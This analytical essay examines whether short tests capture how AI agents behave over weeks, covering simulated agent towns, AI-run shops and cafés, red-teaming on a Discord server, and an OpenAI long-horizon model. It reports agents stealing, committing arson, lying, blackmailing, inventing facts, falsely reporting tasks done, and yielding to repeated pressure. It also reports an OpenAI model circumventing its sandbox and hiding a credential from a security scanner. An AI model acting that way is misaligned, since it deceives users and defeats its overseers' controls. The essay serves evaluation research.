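Akkil and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from the mixed world: "safety is not a static model property but an ecosystem property". If they are right, an evaluator cannot certify an agent by testing it alone, because its conduct will depend on the agents around it. As evidence, they compare the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in its own world with the share in the mixed one.

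| Model | Own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The fall in Grok's violation rate is the largest effect. At 4.6%, the three Grok agents in the mixed world would have committed about 105 violations in 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population held the Grok agents back, and they call such changes, in either direction, normative drift.

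A simpler explanation is that the Grok agents had fewer people to fight. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day, Anchor immediately punched back, and such retaliation continued until everyone died. Retaliation can only continue this way between agents who both hit back. If so, the population still matters, but Grok's agents need not have adopted anyone's norms.

The roles may matter too. In the Grok world, Grok played all ten characters, including Anchor, a conflict mediator whose instructions recommend physical confrontations, and Flora, a resource strategist whose instructions recommend using resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. In the mixed world, Gemini played Anchor and Flora, while Grok played a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. A fairer test would compare Grok's three characters from the mixed world with the same characters in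 the Grok world.

Claude's violation rate rose from zero to 0.04% because of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by Kade, the risk researcher. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora, then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations.

Kade's three violations in the mixed world are too few to show that it changed. In the Claude world it took 1,826 actions and never broke the rules, but even at the mixed world's rate of violations per action, it would have had a one-in-four chance of a clean record. That chance rises to nearly two in three if the three violations count as one episode. A more important difference is that someone burned Kade's home in the mixed world but not in the Claude world.

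An agent with a fixed habit of retaliating will look peaceful among peaceful neighbours and break rules among hostile ones, without learning anything from either. A related model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed a habit of this kind in the repeated games described earlier. The announcement suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but retaliation explains Kade's conduct at least as easily. The difference matters because agents that pick up norms might carry bad habits into their next job, while an agent that only retaliates would stop when the provocation stopped.

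An agent's own model still made more difference than the other models in its world. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed world, or 91%. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, had the most combative role but committed only three. Its rate was 0.6%, compared with 3.1% for Mira and 7.8% for Flora. Neither the model nor the role alone predicts these figures, and such large differences between copies of the same model could be another case of small early events having lasting effects.

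Akkil and colleagues describe the population of the mixed world inconsistently. They say it has a "low-violation majority" when explaining Grok's good behaviour there, and a "high-violation majority" when praising the Claude agents for keeping up their research. Their table fits the first description better, since only two of the ten agents had a violation rate above 2%.

A hostile population didn't change everything about the Claude agents. On day 12, Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions that related aggression to scientific output. The analysis cited earlier work by Kade and gave probabilities for four predictions so that others could score them later. Lovely also built a monument to the agents who had died.

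Claude agents told 18 confirmed lies in their own world and none in the mixed one, where Gemini agents told ten of the twelve confirmed lies. The mixed world had only two Claude agents, so this is weak evidence that the other agents made Claude more honest. If ten agents produce about six episodes of lying in their own world, two would produce about one, and zero would not be surprising.

### Three totals for the same world

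The announcement gives 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and the automatic classifier counted 600. The 91% figure and the rates for the mixed world are based on the breakdown by agent.

Akkil and colleagues explain the highest figure but not why the other two differ. The classifier behind the highest figure counted failed attempts, lies and even diary entries in which an agent recalled an earlier theft, so one theft could count several times. The gap between the other two is more puzzling because the breakdown seems to include threats, such as Kade's, while the crime count leaves them out. The breakdown's total of 237 should therefore be the larger number.

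The breakdown may miss part of the run. It lists 28 arsons by Flora, but another part of the paper gives 56. On day 10 Kade accused Flora of having burned 27 buildings, and Flora burned 12 more on day 12, so if Kade had counted correctly, 28 can't be the total for the whole run. Even so, another 28 arsons would raise the breakdown's total only to 265.

The main findings would probably hold after a recount, though the exact percentages are unreliable. Even if other agents had committed all 115 of the missing crimes, Flora and Mira would still account for 61% of the 352. Grok's rate would match the rate in its own world only if Grok agents had committed about 95 of the missing crimes, which is unlikely if at least 28 of those were Flora's arsons.

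The crime curve for the mixed world, which rose quickly and then levelled off, also has more than one explanation. The paper suggests that the population may have learned restraint, but according to the announcement, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

### What the instructions invited

The agents' instructions encouraged some of the conduct that the study counted. Each agent had a need for influence, which it could satisfy by writing good blog posts, getting proposals accepted or asserting dominance through punches and threats, though the same passage described violence as criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it only if their character was driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". Other lines urged them to act instead of talking and told them that the town held many secrets.

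Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. But a model that burns down a building in a town like this may be playing a character in a game, so its conduct may be a poor guide to what it would do with a real company's files. The same doubt applies to Claude Fable 5 in Vending-Bench, where it knew it was in a simulation. The differences between models are real, since all of them read the same text, but they could be differences in how readily a model plays along.

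Akkil and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran each configuration several times and found the same general pattern, but they published figures from only one run per world, so the study can't support a ranking of models. They also used the cheaper versions of most of the models because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing. The companies' strongest models might behave differently.

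### Newer models under staged attack

Emergence AI began a second study on 29 June 2026 and released the results in September. According to the Hungarian news site Qubit's article *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the study had eight worlds of ten agents. Seven used one model each: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth used a mix of models. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that most worlds ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The Grok world again died out on the fourth day, although it used a newer model.

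The main change was that the researchers attacked the worlds. On day 4 they began a phishing campaign in three waves. The first message was anonymous and linked to a page that promised free credits and offered code to run. The second seemed to come from a neighbour. The third contained the code itself, so agents no longer had to follow a link. On day 10 the researchers forged a town hall memo saying that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI, including the town. On day 13 they added a search tool that let any agent read the others' private diaries, with a notice that the data came from a hack.

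In all seven worlds that lasted long enough to face the phishing, agents recognised the threat and warned the others, but this often didn't protect them. In the Gemini world, one agent identified the attack within minutes, but all ten agents came into contact with it. One used the attacker's code to raise its own bank balance. Three days later it burned down the bank, reasoning that this would create new money through a fault in the system. The town's money went to accounts that the attacker had named.

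Part of the gap arises because one agent gives a warning and another runs the code. But some agents acted against what they themselves had said or worked out. The agent that had identified the phishing later used the attacker's style to trick its neighbours out of money. In the Qwen world, one agent said it would not read other people's notes because integrity mattered more, then searched them six times for secrets it could use for blackmail.

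A short test could detect whether an agent opens a phishing link, but it would be less likely to detect what happens to the attack afterwards. Three agents in the Mistral world saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as "valuable technical documentation". In the Gemini world, an agent found the link in an old message 46 hours after the campaign had ended and tried to open it again, although the researchers had already taken the page down. Agents did not clean up the traces in any of the worlds. An agent that avoids the attack on day 4 may therefore still encounter it on day 6, in a neighbour's message or in its own notes.

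The Gemini agent that went back to the link said it wanted to discover the system's secrets. Every agent in the first study was told in its instructions that there were many secrets to uncover. If the second study kept that line, some of the apparent recklessness came from agents following their instructions.

False beliefs lasted even longer. No world's agents checked the forged memo before reacting to it. Within minutes, agents in the Gemini world had made up a parallel world and begun planning to escape to it. They passed the first of six constitutional amendments 78 minutes after the memo. Agents in the DeepSeek world established within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law had passed, and one of them published a correction. But over the next five days, agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them made by the agent that published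 the correction.

This looks like a feedback loop. The false claim was in many agents' memories and messages, and one public correction didn't remove it. Some of the 500 queries may also have come from agents who were still checking the story. Counting mentions doesn't easily separate belief from discussion. Similarly, the classifier in the first study flagged agents for reporting real crimes.

The worlds differed most in how they treated the leaked diaries. In the Gemini world, nine agents made 185 searches, 140 of them by a single agent. In the GPT-5.5 world, agents made 11 searches, all to check what had leaked about themselves. Six minutes after the leak, one of these agents publicly promised not to search the others' diaries for blackmail material. Another offered two credits to anyone who could prove that a vote or decision had relied on leaked material.

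Agents in one world also tried to contact people outside the simulation, and persisted after the researchers had restricted them.

The second study only partly agrees with the first on the effect of mixing models. According to Inc. Russia, some models' agents committed dozens or hundreds of harmful acts a day when they lived only with each other, but almost none when they lived among other models. Grok's agents, however, committed violent or illegal acts more often than the others even in the mixed world. In the first study, mixing had reduced violations by Grok's agents roughly tenfold, and Gemini's agents had been by far the worst. The model versions had changed between the studies and the researchers ran each world only once, so either result could be unusual.

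The clearest sign that agents influence each other may be their vocabulary. Each of the eight towns developed its own jargon, and Qubit reports that in every case a single agent coined a phrase that the others adopted within days. Agents in the GPT-5.5 town used "clean null" 863 times for a search that had reliably found nothing. In the Mistral town, "the ledger remembers who", meaning that past deeds will come up again, occurred 4,927 times. Agents repeat phrases without being provoked, so this spread can't be retaliation. But it doesn't show that agents pick up habits of theft as easily.

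Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, mentions seven worlds instead of eight but describes similar behaviour, including a vote to delete another agent after the voters had accepted false information without checking it. Emergence AI concludes that developers should build protection into the software around an agent instead of relying on its judgment, so that it can't run code from a stranger or send money to an unknown address even if it tries. Qubit notes that the company sells services based on this principle, but also that the experiment's data are public. The advice is still plausible, since a blocked action fails however the agent reasons, but neither study compared worlds with and without such controls.

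### Cooperation on a fixed task

Both Emergence World studies let agents choose their own aims, which makes it hard to tell incompetence from bad character. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures competence more directly. The benchmark has 100 hand-designed tasks in an online role-playing game and 100 variants written by a model. Between 3 and 20 agents with different skills work together on each task, for example by mining ore, smelting it and forging swords. No agent can finish alone or see what the others are thinking, so they have to coordinate by chat. Each task ends after 25 to 55 rounds.

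Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the hand-designed tasks, compared with 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% for GPT-5 Mini and 20% for DeepSeek R1-70B. On the variants, which changed details such as the goal or the starting positions, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 26%, GPT-5 Mini to 21% and DeepSeek R1-70B to 10%. Agents failed to share important information, duplicated each other's work and lost track of shared plans.

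Shu and colleagues also report that fewer than a third of the best model's actions contributed to the result. This probably overstates the waste, because every failed task scores zero. For successful tasks, a language model traces back which actions made the success possible. If the average of 0.32 covers all tasks and the model succeeded in 52% of them, about 62% of its actions contributed in the tasks it completed. The same calculation gives between 57% and 65% for the other three models. The models therefore differ mainly in how often their teams succeed, and much less in how much effort successful teams waste.

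These results differ from how agents behaved in Emergence World. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated best on AgentWorld's tasks, but its agents in Emergence World committed 683 crimes. Survival tasks were the easiest kind in AgentWorld, yet ten GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World let themselves run out of energy within a week. In AgentWorld, each agent receives a goal and a guide to the relevant rules at the start. Agents in Emergence World knew they would die without energy, but they had more than a hundred other things they could do and had to decide for themselves when to earn credits and go home to recharge.

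## What has happened when agents ran for weeks among real people?

Since 2025, companies and researchers have put agents to work for weeks among real people in offices, a shop, a café and a temporary village. These deployments were small, most had no control group, and people stepped in when an agent got into serious trouble. Some of the agents' behavior took days to develop, but many of their mistakes could have happened in the first hour.

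### Customers who learned to bargain

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, the agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices, email wholesalers and chat with customers on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesalers, without telling the agent.

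Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees, and they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but customers talked it into handing out numerous discount codes. Many other people then used those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a tungsten cube had set off a run of orders for metal objects, and the agent quoted prices for these without checking what they would cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

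All four dynamics seem to be present here. Customers adapted by learning which appeals worked. The shop got a reputation for giving discounts easily, since people who had not won one themselves cited other people's. The losses accumulated, and customers used each concession to argue for the next. The evidence is stronger for the discounts and the losses than for the reputation, because nobody measured how word of the discounts spread.

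One employee asked why the agent offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. At that discount, the shop loses money on anything it has marked up by less than a third. The agent called the employee's point excellent and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The agent may have relapsed because it lost track of its decision, rather than because customers renewed their pressure. Its full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it relied on its notes, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among the agent's main difficulties. An agent that had lost track of its decision would have relapsed with any customers. Anthropic also suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to requests, which would be a problem from the first conversation.

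A closed one-hour test would have caught several of the other failures. The agent passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold cola for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. A test with a single simulated customer would have recorded one discount code worth a few dollars, but not the colleagues who later asked for the same deal.

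On 31 March the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it became alarmed and tried to email Anthropic's security team many times. The agent then realised that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it as a joke, and it went back to work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered. The company had misled it about parts of the setup, which may have contributed. The invented memory of the meeting seems to have helped end the episode, and nothing in the shop would have corrected that memory.

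### Why the second phase went better

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by December 2025. The shop had a second machine in San Francisco and had opened in New York and London. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had given it software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

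Anthropic also added a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash that set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Afterwards, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many.

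These changes could easily have cancelled out. Suppose every item costs $10, and the shop used to grant 100 discounts of 25% and ten full refunds, giving up $250 and $100, or $350 in all. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, it would give up $50 and $300, which is the same total, but a test that counted only discounts would show a large improvement. These starting figures are made up, but Anthropic itself says the business may have started to make money in spite of the chief executive.

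Anthropic says its staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. In a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had voted the same way. The shop agent believed this and announced that a human employee had won the job of chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

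An evaluator who tested the agent on the first phase's discount requests would therefore have found it much improved and missed its new problems, just as replaying old emails to a shop misses what its customers have since learned. A one-hour test could easily include the onion contract once somebody has thought of it, but finding it took longer because it required many customers with time to look for weaknesses.

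Anthropic then let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom use the agent, to find customers who hadn't lost interest. The agent refused inappropriate requests at first, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Then about 70 journalists got access to its Slack channel, and one talked it into an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All" after some 140 messages. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", according to the newspaper's account quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. The reporters tested the setups from both phases, so the collapse doesn't reflect on the newer one alone. Still, it is a reason to think that some of the improvement in Anthropic's office came from customers getting bored.

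### Seven machines and a crisis over refunds

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) lists more than 500 users, six language models and total sales of over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, although the company's staff regularly intervened. These results are not independent of Project Vend, since agents in the report use the name Vendings and Stuff, which Anthropic's agent had chosen for its business.

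In one incident, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1. When a customer wanted to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these, corrected the agent's arithmetic, and received $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. After someone asked whether the promotion was affordable, the agent sought guidance from Andon Labs and eventually cancelled the orders, which avoided most of the loss.

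Andon Labs attributes an agent's willingness to sell a car for $1 to a lack of general reasoning and intuition, a weakness that a one-hour test could also have found. But there was also a feedback loop. A customer had earlier asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs thought it seemed more focused on raising those scores than on making a profit. So one customer's request changed how the agent treated other customers. Reminders about profit from staff or well-meaning customers helped it refocus on profit.

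Other loops involved no customers. Andon Labs found that many models used increasingly grandiose language as they reread their own messages and answered other agents. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, a chief executive agent filled its reasoning with talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, agents stopped using their tools efficiently. Before Anthropic gave its two shop agents firmer instructions, it sometimes found that they had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". One entry about the payment crisis came after a wait of little more than half an hour, but it concerned task number 442. A test of the same length that started with an empty task list might have run without trouble.

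Most of Andon Labs' examples of deception could have been recorded in a single conversation. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and described the tool's inputs in detail when challenged. Another agent invented a pricing team and, when asked, named its four members. Andon Labs says practically all the deception it found was of this kind, in which an agent makes something up to please a customer.

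Andon Labs saw no agent resist shutdown or maintenance. In a deployment with two operating agents and a chief executive, neither operating agent tried to get around the chief executive's decisions in months of working together. A one-hour test could not have provided this evidence. But the agents were also bad at business, and an agent that can't keep its shop solvent would probably also be bad at gaining control over it.

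The company also kept the most serious decisions away from its agents. People once copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and used it to persuade an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody received one because a person still had to approve each purchase. Such safeguards make live deployments acceptable, but they also remove some of the consequences that long deployments are meant to reveal. At most sites, customers also tried to fool the agent several times a day, and the company accepts that this may make the deployments less realistic.

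### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to premises open to the public. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chose the products and their prices. Luna also posted job advertisements and held phone interviews to recruit the human staff it needed, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, and Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers. In Stockholm, the café's lead agent also screened CVs, held interviews and offered jobs when the café needed a barista.

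Within two weeks of the store opening, Luna had made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. According to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026), it also paid women less per hour than men. With only three employees, one person's experience or negotiating could explain the gap. The gap could also reflect bias that a short test of hiring decisions would detect, if an evaluator varied only the applicant's sex.

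The candles are more clearly a problem of duration. A single order looks sensible in a one-hour test, but it is a mistake for the agent to order more while the last lot is still on the shelf. Poor memory or stock records would be enough to cause this, even if no supplier or customer changed their behaviour.

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post about its work, Luna said it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to staff schedules without prior human approval, and that it could technically fire people. An agent's description of its own powers is weak evidence, especially after the invented pricing team. Andon Labs says that it formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and has people who oversee them. Luna's owners also gave it most of its authority at the start, so we can't learn from the store how an agent's permissions grow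 as people come to trust it.

The café agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that the baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers. A one-hour test with a list of the café's equipment could have revealed the egg mistake. The shelf is an example of reputation, because staff who remember the eggs will probably check the next order more carefully. It is less clear whether the agent considered their opinion of it.

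### Two weeks of deliberate pressure

Vending customers looked for weaknesses mostly for fun, but twenty AI researchers did so more systematically over two weeks in February 2026, while also making ordinary requests. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deployed six agents on a Discord chat server, each with a lasting memory, an email account and unrestricted command-line access. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents were told to help any researcher who asked, but each also had an owner whose instructions were supposed to take priority.

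*Agents of Chaos* has eleven main case studies, and the project's website adds five attacks that failed. The site classes ten of these 16 cases as vulnerabilities and six as safe behaviour. Several times, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An evaluator can find such false reports in an hour by checking the files. The ten vulnerabilities differ in how much they depend on history, as these five examples show.

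| What happened | What a one-hour test would probably have recorded |
|---|---|
| An agent gave in to a researcher after more than 12 refusals | Refusals |
| A user edited a shared document that an agent had helped to write, and the agent followed the new instructions | A harmless document |
| Large attachments and growing memory files brought down an agent's email server | One attachment, stored without trouble |
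| An agent refused to "share" private emails but agreed to "forward" them | The same failure |
| An agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret | The same failure |

Persistence alone could explain why the agent gave in after so many refusals. If it had a fixed 5% chance of agreeing to each request, 13 requests would succeed at least once about 49% of the time. An evaluator could estimate that 5% from many short runs and calculate the effect of repeated requests. But the researcher also used the agent's earlier violation of someone's privacy to justify ever larger demands, from removing names to deleting its memory and leaving the server. An agent with no past would not have had that violation to make up for.

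Agents can also be vulnerable when they lack history. One attacker changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and messaged the agent in a channel where it had no earlier conversation to compare with. The agent accepted the name, rewrote its own files and handed over administrator access. A test that starts with no history might therefore overstate how easy it is to impersonate an owner the agent already knows. When someone emailed the two Claude agents, posing as their owner and claiming that the real account was compromised, both rejected the message. Their method of checking was circular, though, so it may fail next time.

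The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, also coordinated a defence without being asked. A researcher had made the same suspicious request to each of them separately. Doug recognised the pattern, warned Mira and explained the danger, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. Adaptation and reputation helped the agents here, since what one learned about a person changed how the other would treat him. Testing each agent alone would have missed the warning. However, this happened only once, between agents with the same model and owner, which might trust each other more readily than agents belonging to strangers.

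Agents can also spread bad habits through the same channels. The agent that followed the altered document also tried to shut down other agents and passed the document on to them. Shapira and colleagues argue that a more capable model would fix some of the failures, but that others come from the system's design, such as its trust in a web document that somebody else can edit. The two models can't be compared fairly from these cases, because one of the Kimi agents, Ash, took part in half of them. Ash also refused more than 14 different attempts to slip it hidden instructions.

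### 239 agents in a temporary village

The agents in that study worked among people who mostly wanted to break them. By contrast, in June 2026, residents of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long event in Healdsburg, California, could each have a personal agent meant to serve them. The organisers expected more than 500 people over the month, with about 150 there at any one time, according to Edge Esmeralda (2026). The agents recommended events, signed people up for them and negotiated introductions with other residents' agents.

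Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' own account, reports 239 agents, 17.5 billion tokens and 4,866 recorded messages from residents. That is only about 20 messages per agent, but about 3.6 million tokens per message. The token count is high partly because agents reread a lot of text at every turn, but it also suggests that they did much of their work with nobody watching, including 11,593 negotiation sessions with each other.

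These negotiations began with 505 wishes residents had told their agents. The agents identified 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to residents. In 147 cases both people agreed and began to chat. The median negotiation behind an accepted introduction lasted 4.9 seconds, while the median time from discovery until both people had said yes was 20 hours. A closed test with simulated residents could measure how long the agents negotiated but would have to make up how long people took to agree. The organisers did not report how many of the 147 introductions led to lasting relationships, and list this as a question for their next trial.

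Residents adapted to the agents as well. About twenty wrote explicit policies for how their agent should negotiate, without being prompted. Others built games, memory systems and a public forum, where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), two apparent agents in one forum discussion turned out to be a single account. This could have been a trick or a configuration error, but either way a reputation is of little use if readers can't tell who is speaking. Another agent proposed packaging the forum's discussions and selling them, and argued for several rounds with agents who objected.

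Some agents also gained influence within weeks, going from finding dinner to helping spend $10,000 of community money. Residents used their agents to create 82 personas, which judged 35 proposals over ten rounds of $1,000 each. The purchases included filament for 3D printers and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. Residents did not confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another corrected a vote. The organisers think people would need clear ways to authorise, correct and withdraw such decisions in consequential settings.

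Some failures did not take a month to appear. A few messages after setting up an agent, an early tester found invented details in its summary of them. The agents also used up their shared credits for running models, although each was working for its own resident. A one-hour test of a single agent would have shown a helpful assistant that used few credits. Because the problem comes from the number of agents sharing credits, a one-hour test with all 239 might have revealed it.

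The overload is harder to attribute to the agents. Some residents had more promising conversations than they could fit in, and after one talk, four or five people messaged the same person asking to meet. But the agents suggested only 572 connections in a month, or about 2.4 per agent, and an event of this kind would be crowded even without them. There was no comparison village without agents.

### Persistence without a hostile customer

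Even when nobody reacts to an agent, more time gives it more chances to do something its developers did not expect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

In one incident, staff had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public project it was working on asked for results on a public website. The model followed the project's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way around the sandbox's restrictions so it could publish. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough,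 because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

No counterparty provoked either incident, so neither is evidence of adaptation or reputation. A closed test could have revealed the same persistence if it had run long enough and included a barrier worth getting around. A one-hour test might have ended just before the model got through, and recorded that the agent failed to publish anything. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer. Some of the apparent determination to break rules may therefore have been forgetfulness.

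The consequences of the publication did depend on other people. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's contribution, but other participants in the project had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, and another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, built on it in its own entry. Unlike a file in a sandbox, the idea could not be deleted once competitors knew it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, gave users a better view of the model's actions, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and staff judged all the misconduct that the safeguards missed to be low severity. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. It gave no rates for either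 result and had an interest in showing that its fix had worked. Several weeks is also a short time to observe a model built to work on a single task for days or weeks.

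## Do simulated counterparties behave like real ones?

Live deployments are slow, few and hard to repeat. Simulations avoid these problems, but their customers and suppliers are usually language models. These models can give misleading results for four reasons: they are too agreeable, they resemble the agent under test, they rarely act like the few people determined to exploit it, and they have no real stake in the outcome. The best measurements of how closely simulated customers match real ones come from customer-service tests, in which an agent changes a flight or handles a return in a single conversation. If simulated customers differ from people within a few minutes, they are unlikely to become more realistic over several weeks.

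### Customers who are too polite

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a well-known test of this kind. In 165 airline and retail tasks, 451 crowd workers and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

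The transcripts suggest why. In the transcripts, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with about 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might only say that they needed help with a return. When things went wrong, people complained, while simulators more often politely tried another approach. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this tendency "benevolence bias".

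Tests with simulated customers don't always overstate an agent's success, though. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks according to how often an agent had completed them in five attempts with a simulated customer. On the tasks it had never completed, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On those it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of the first gap is probably luck, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Luck is a poor explanation for the second gap, because it would move the result up from 60% towards the agent's average on all the retail tasks, which was about 68%. An evaluator therefore can't correct for simulated customers by subtracting a fixed number of points.

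Asking the model to be less agreeable is not a simple fix either. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall human-likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, where separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other. The average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

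### Language models that resemble one another

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, studied the variety of users instead of their average manners. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, for example how fully they specified a request, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 types. The main measure of what simulators miss is

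gap = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c))

P(c) is the share of real users of type c, and Q(c) is the share of simulated users of that type. The gap is zero if the shares match and grows when simulators leave out types that are common among real users. Two sets of real coding users differed by 0.025, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.260. For writing, the figures were 0.016 and 0.392, and the closest simulator had been trained on data that overlapped with the test.

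Most of the simulators behaved like one another, so if an agent does equally well with three of them, those results may amount to only one test. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, but mixing dissimilar simulators did help. In a preliminary experiment with one small Qwen model, the raw version resembled real writers more than the version its developer had trained as an assistant. Assistant training could be one reason simulated customers sound like the agents they talk to, since nearly every agent has also had it.

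There is less evidence that this resemblance distorts an agent's results. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67.8% with GPT-4o. The rate varied less from run to run with GPT-4o as the customer than with Sonnet 3.7. The researchers suggest that results may be more stable when the agent and customer models are similar, but they ran each pairing only three times, and a difference in spread that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

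Models may also share blind spots that people don't have. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, for example, most models failed to treat strangers differently from a fixed partner.

### The missing exploiter

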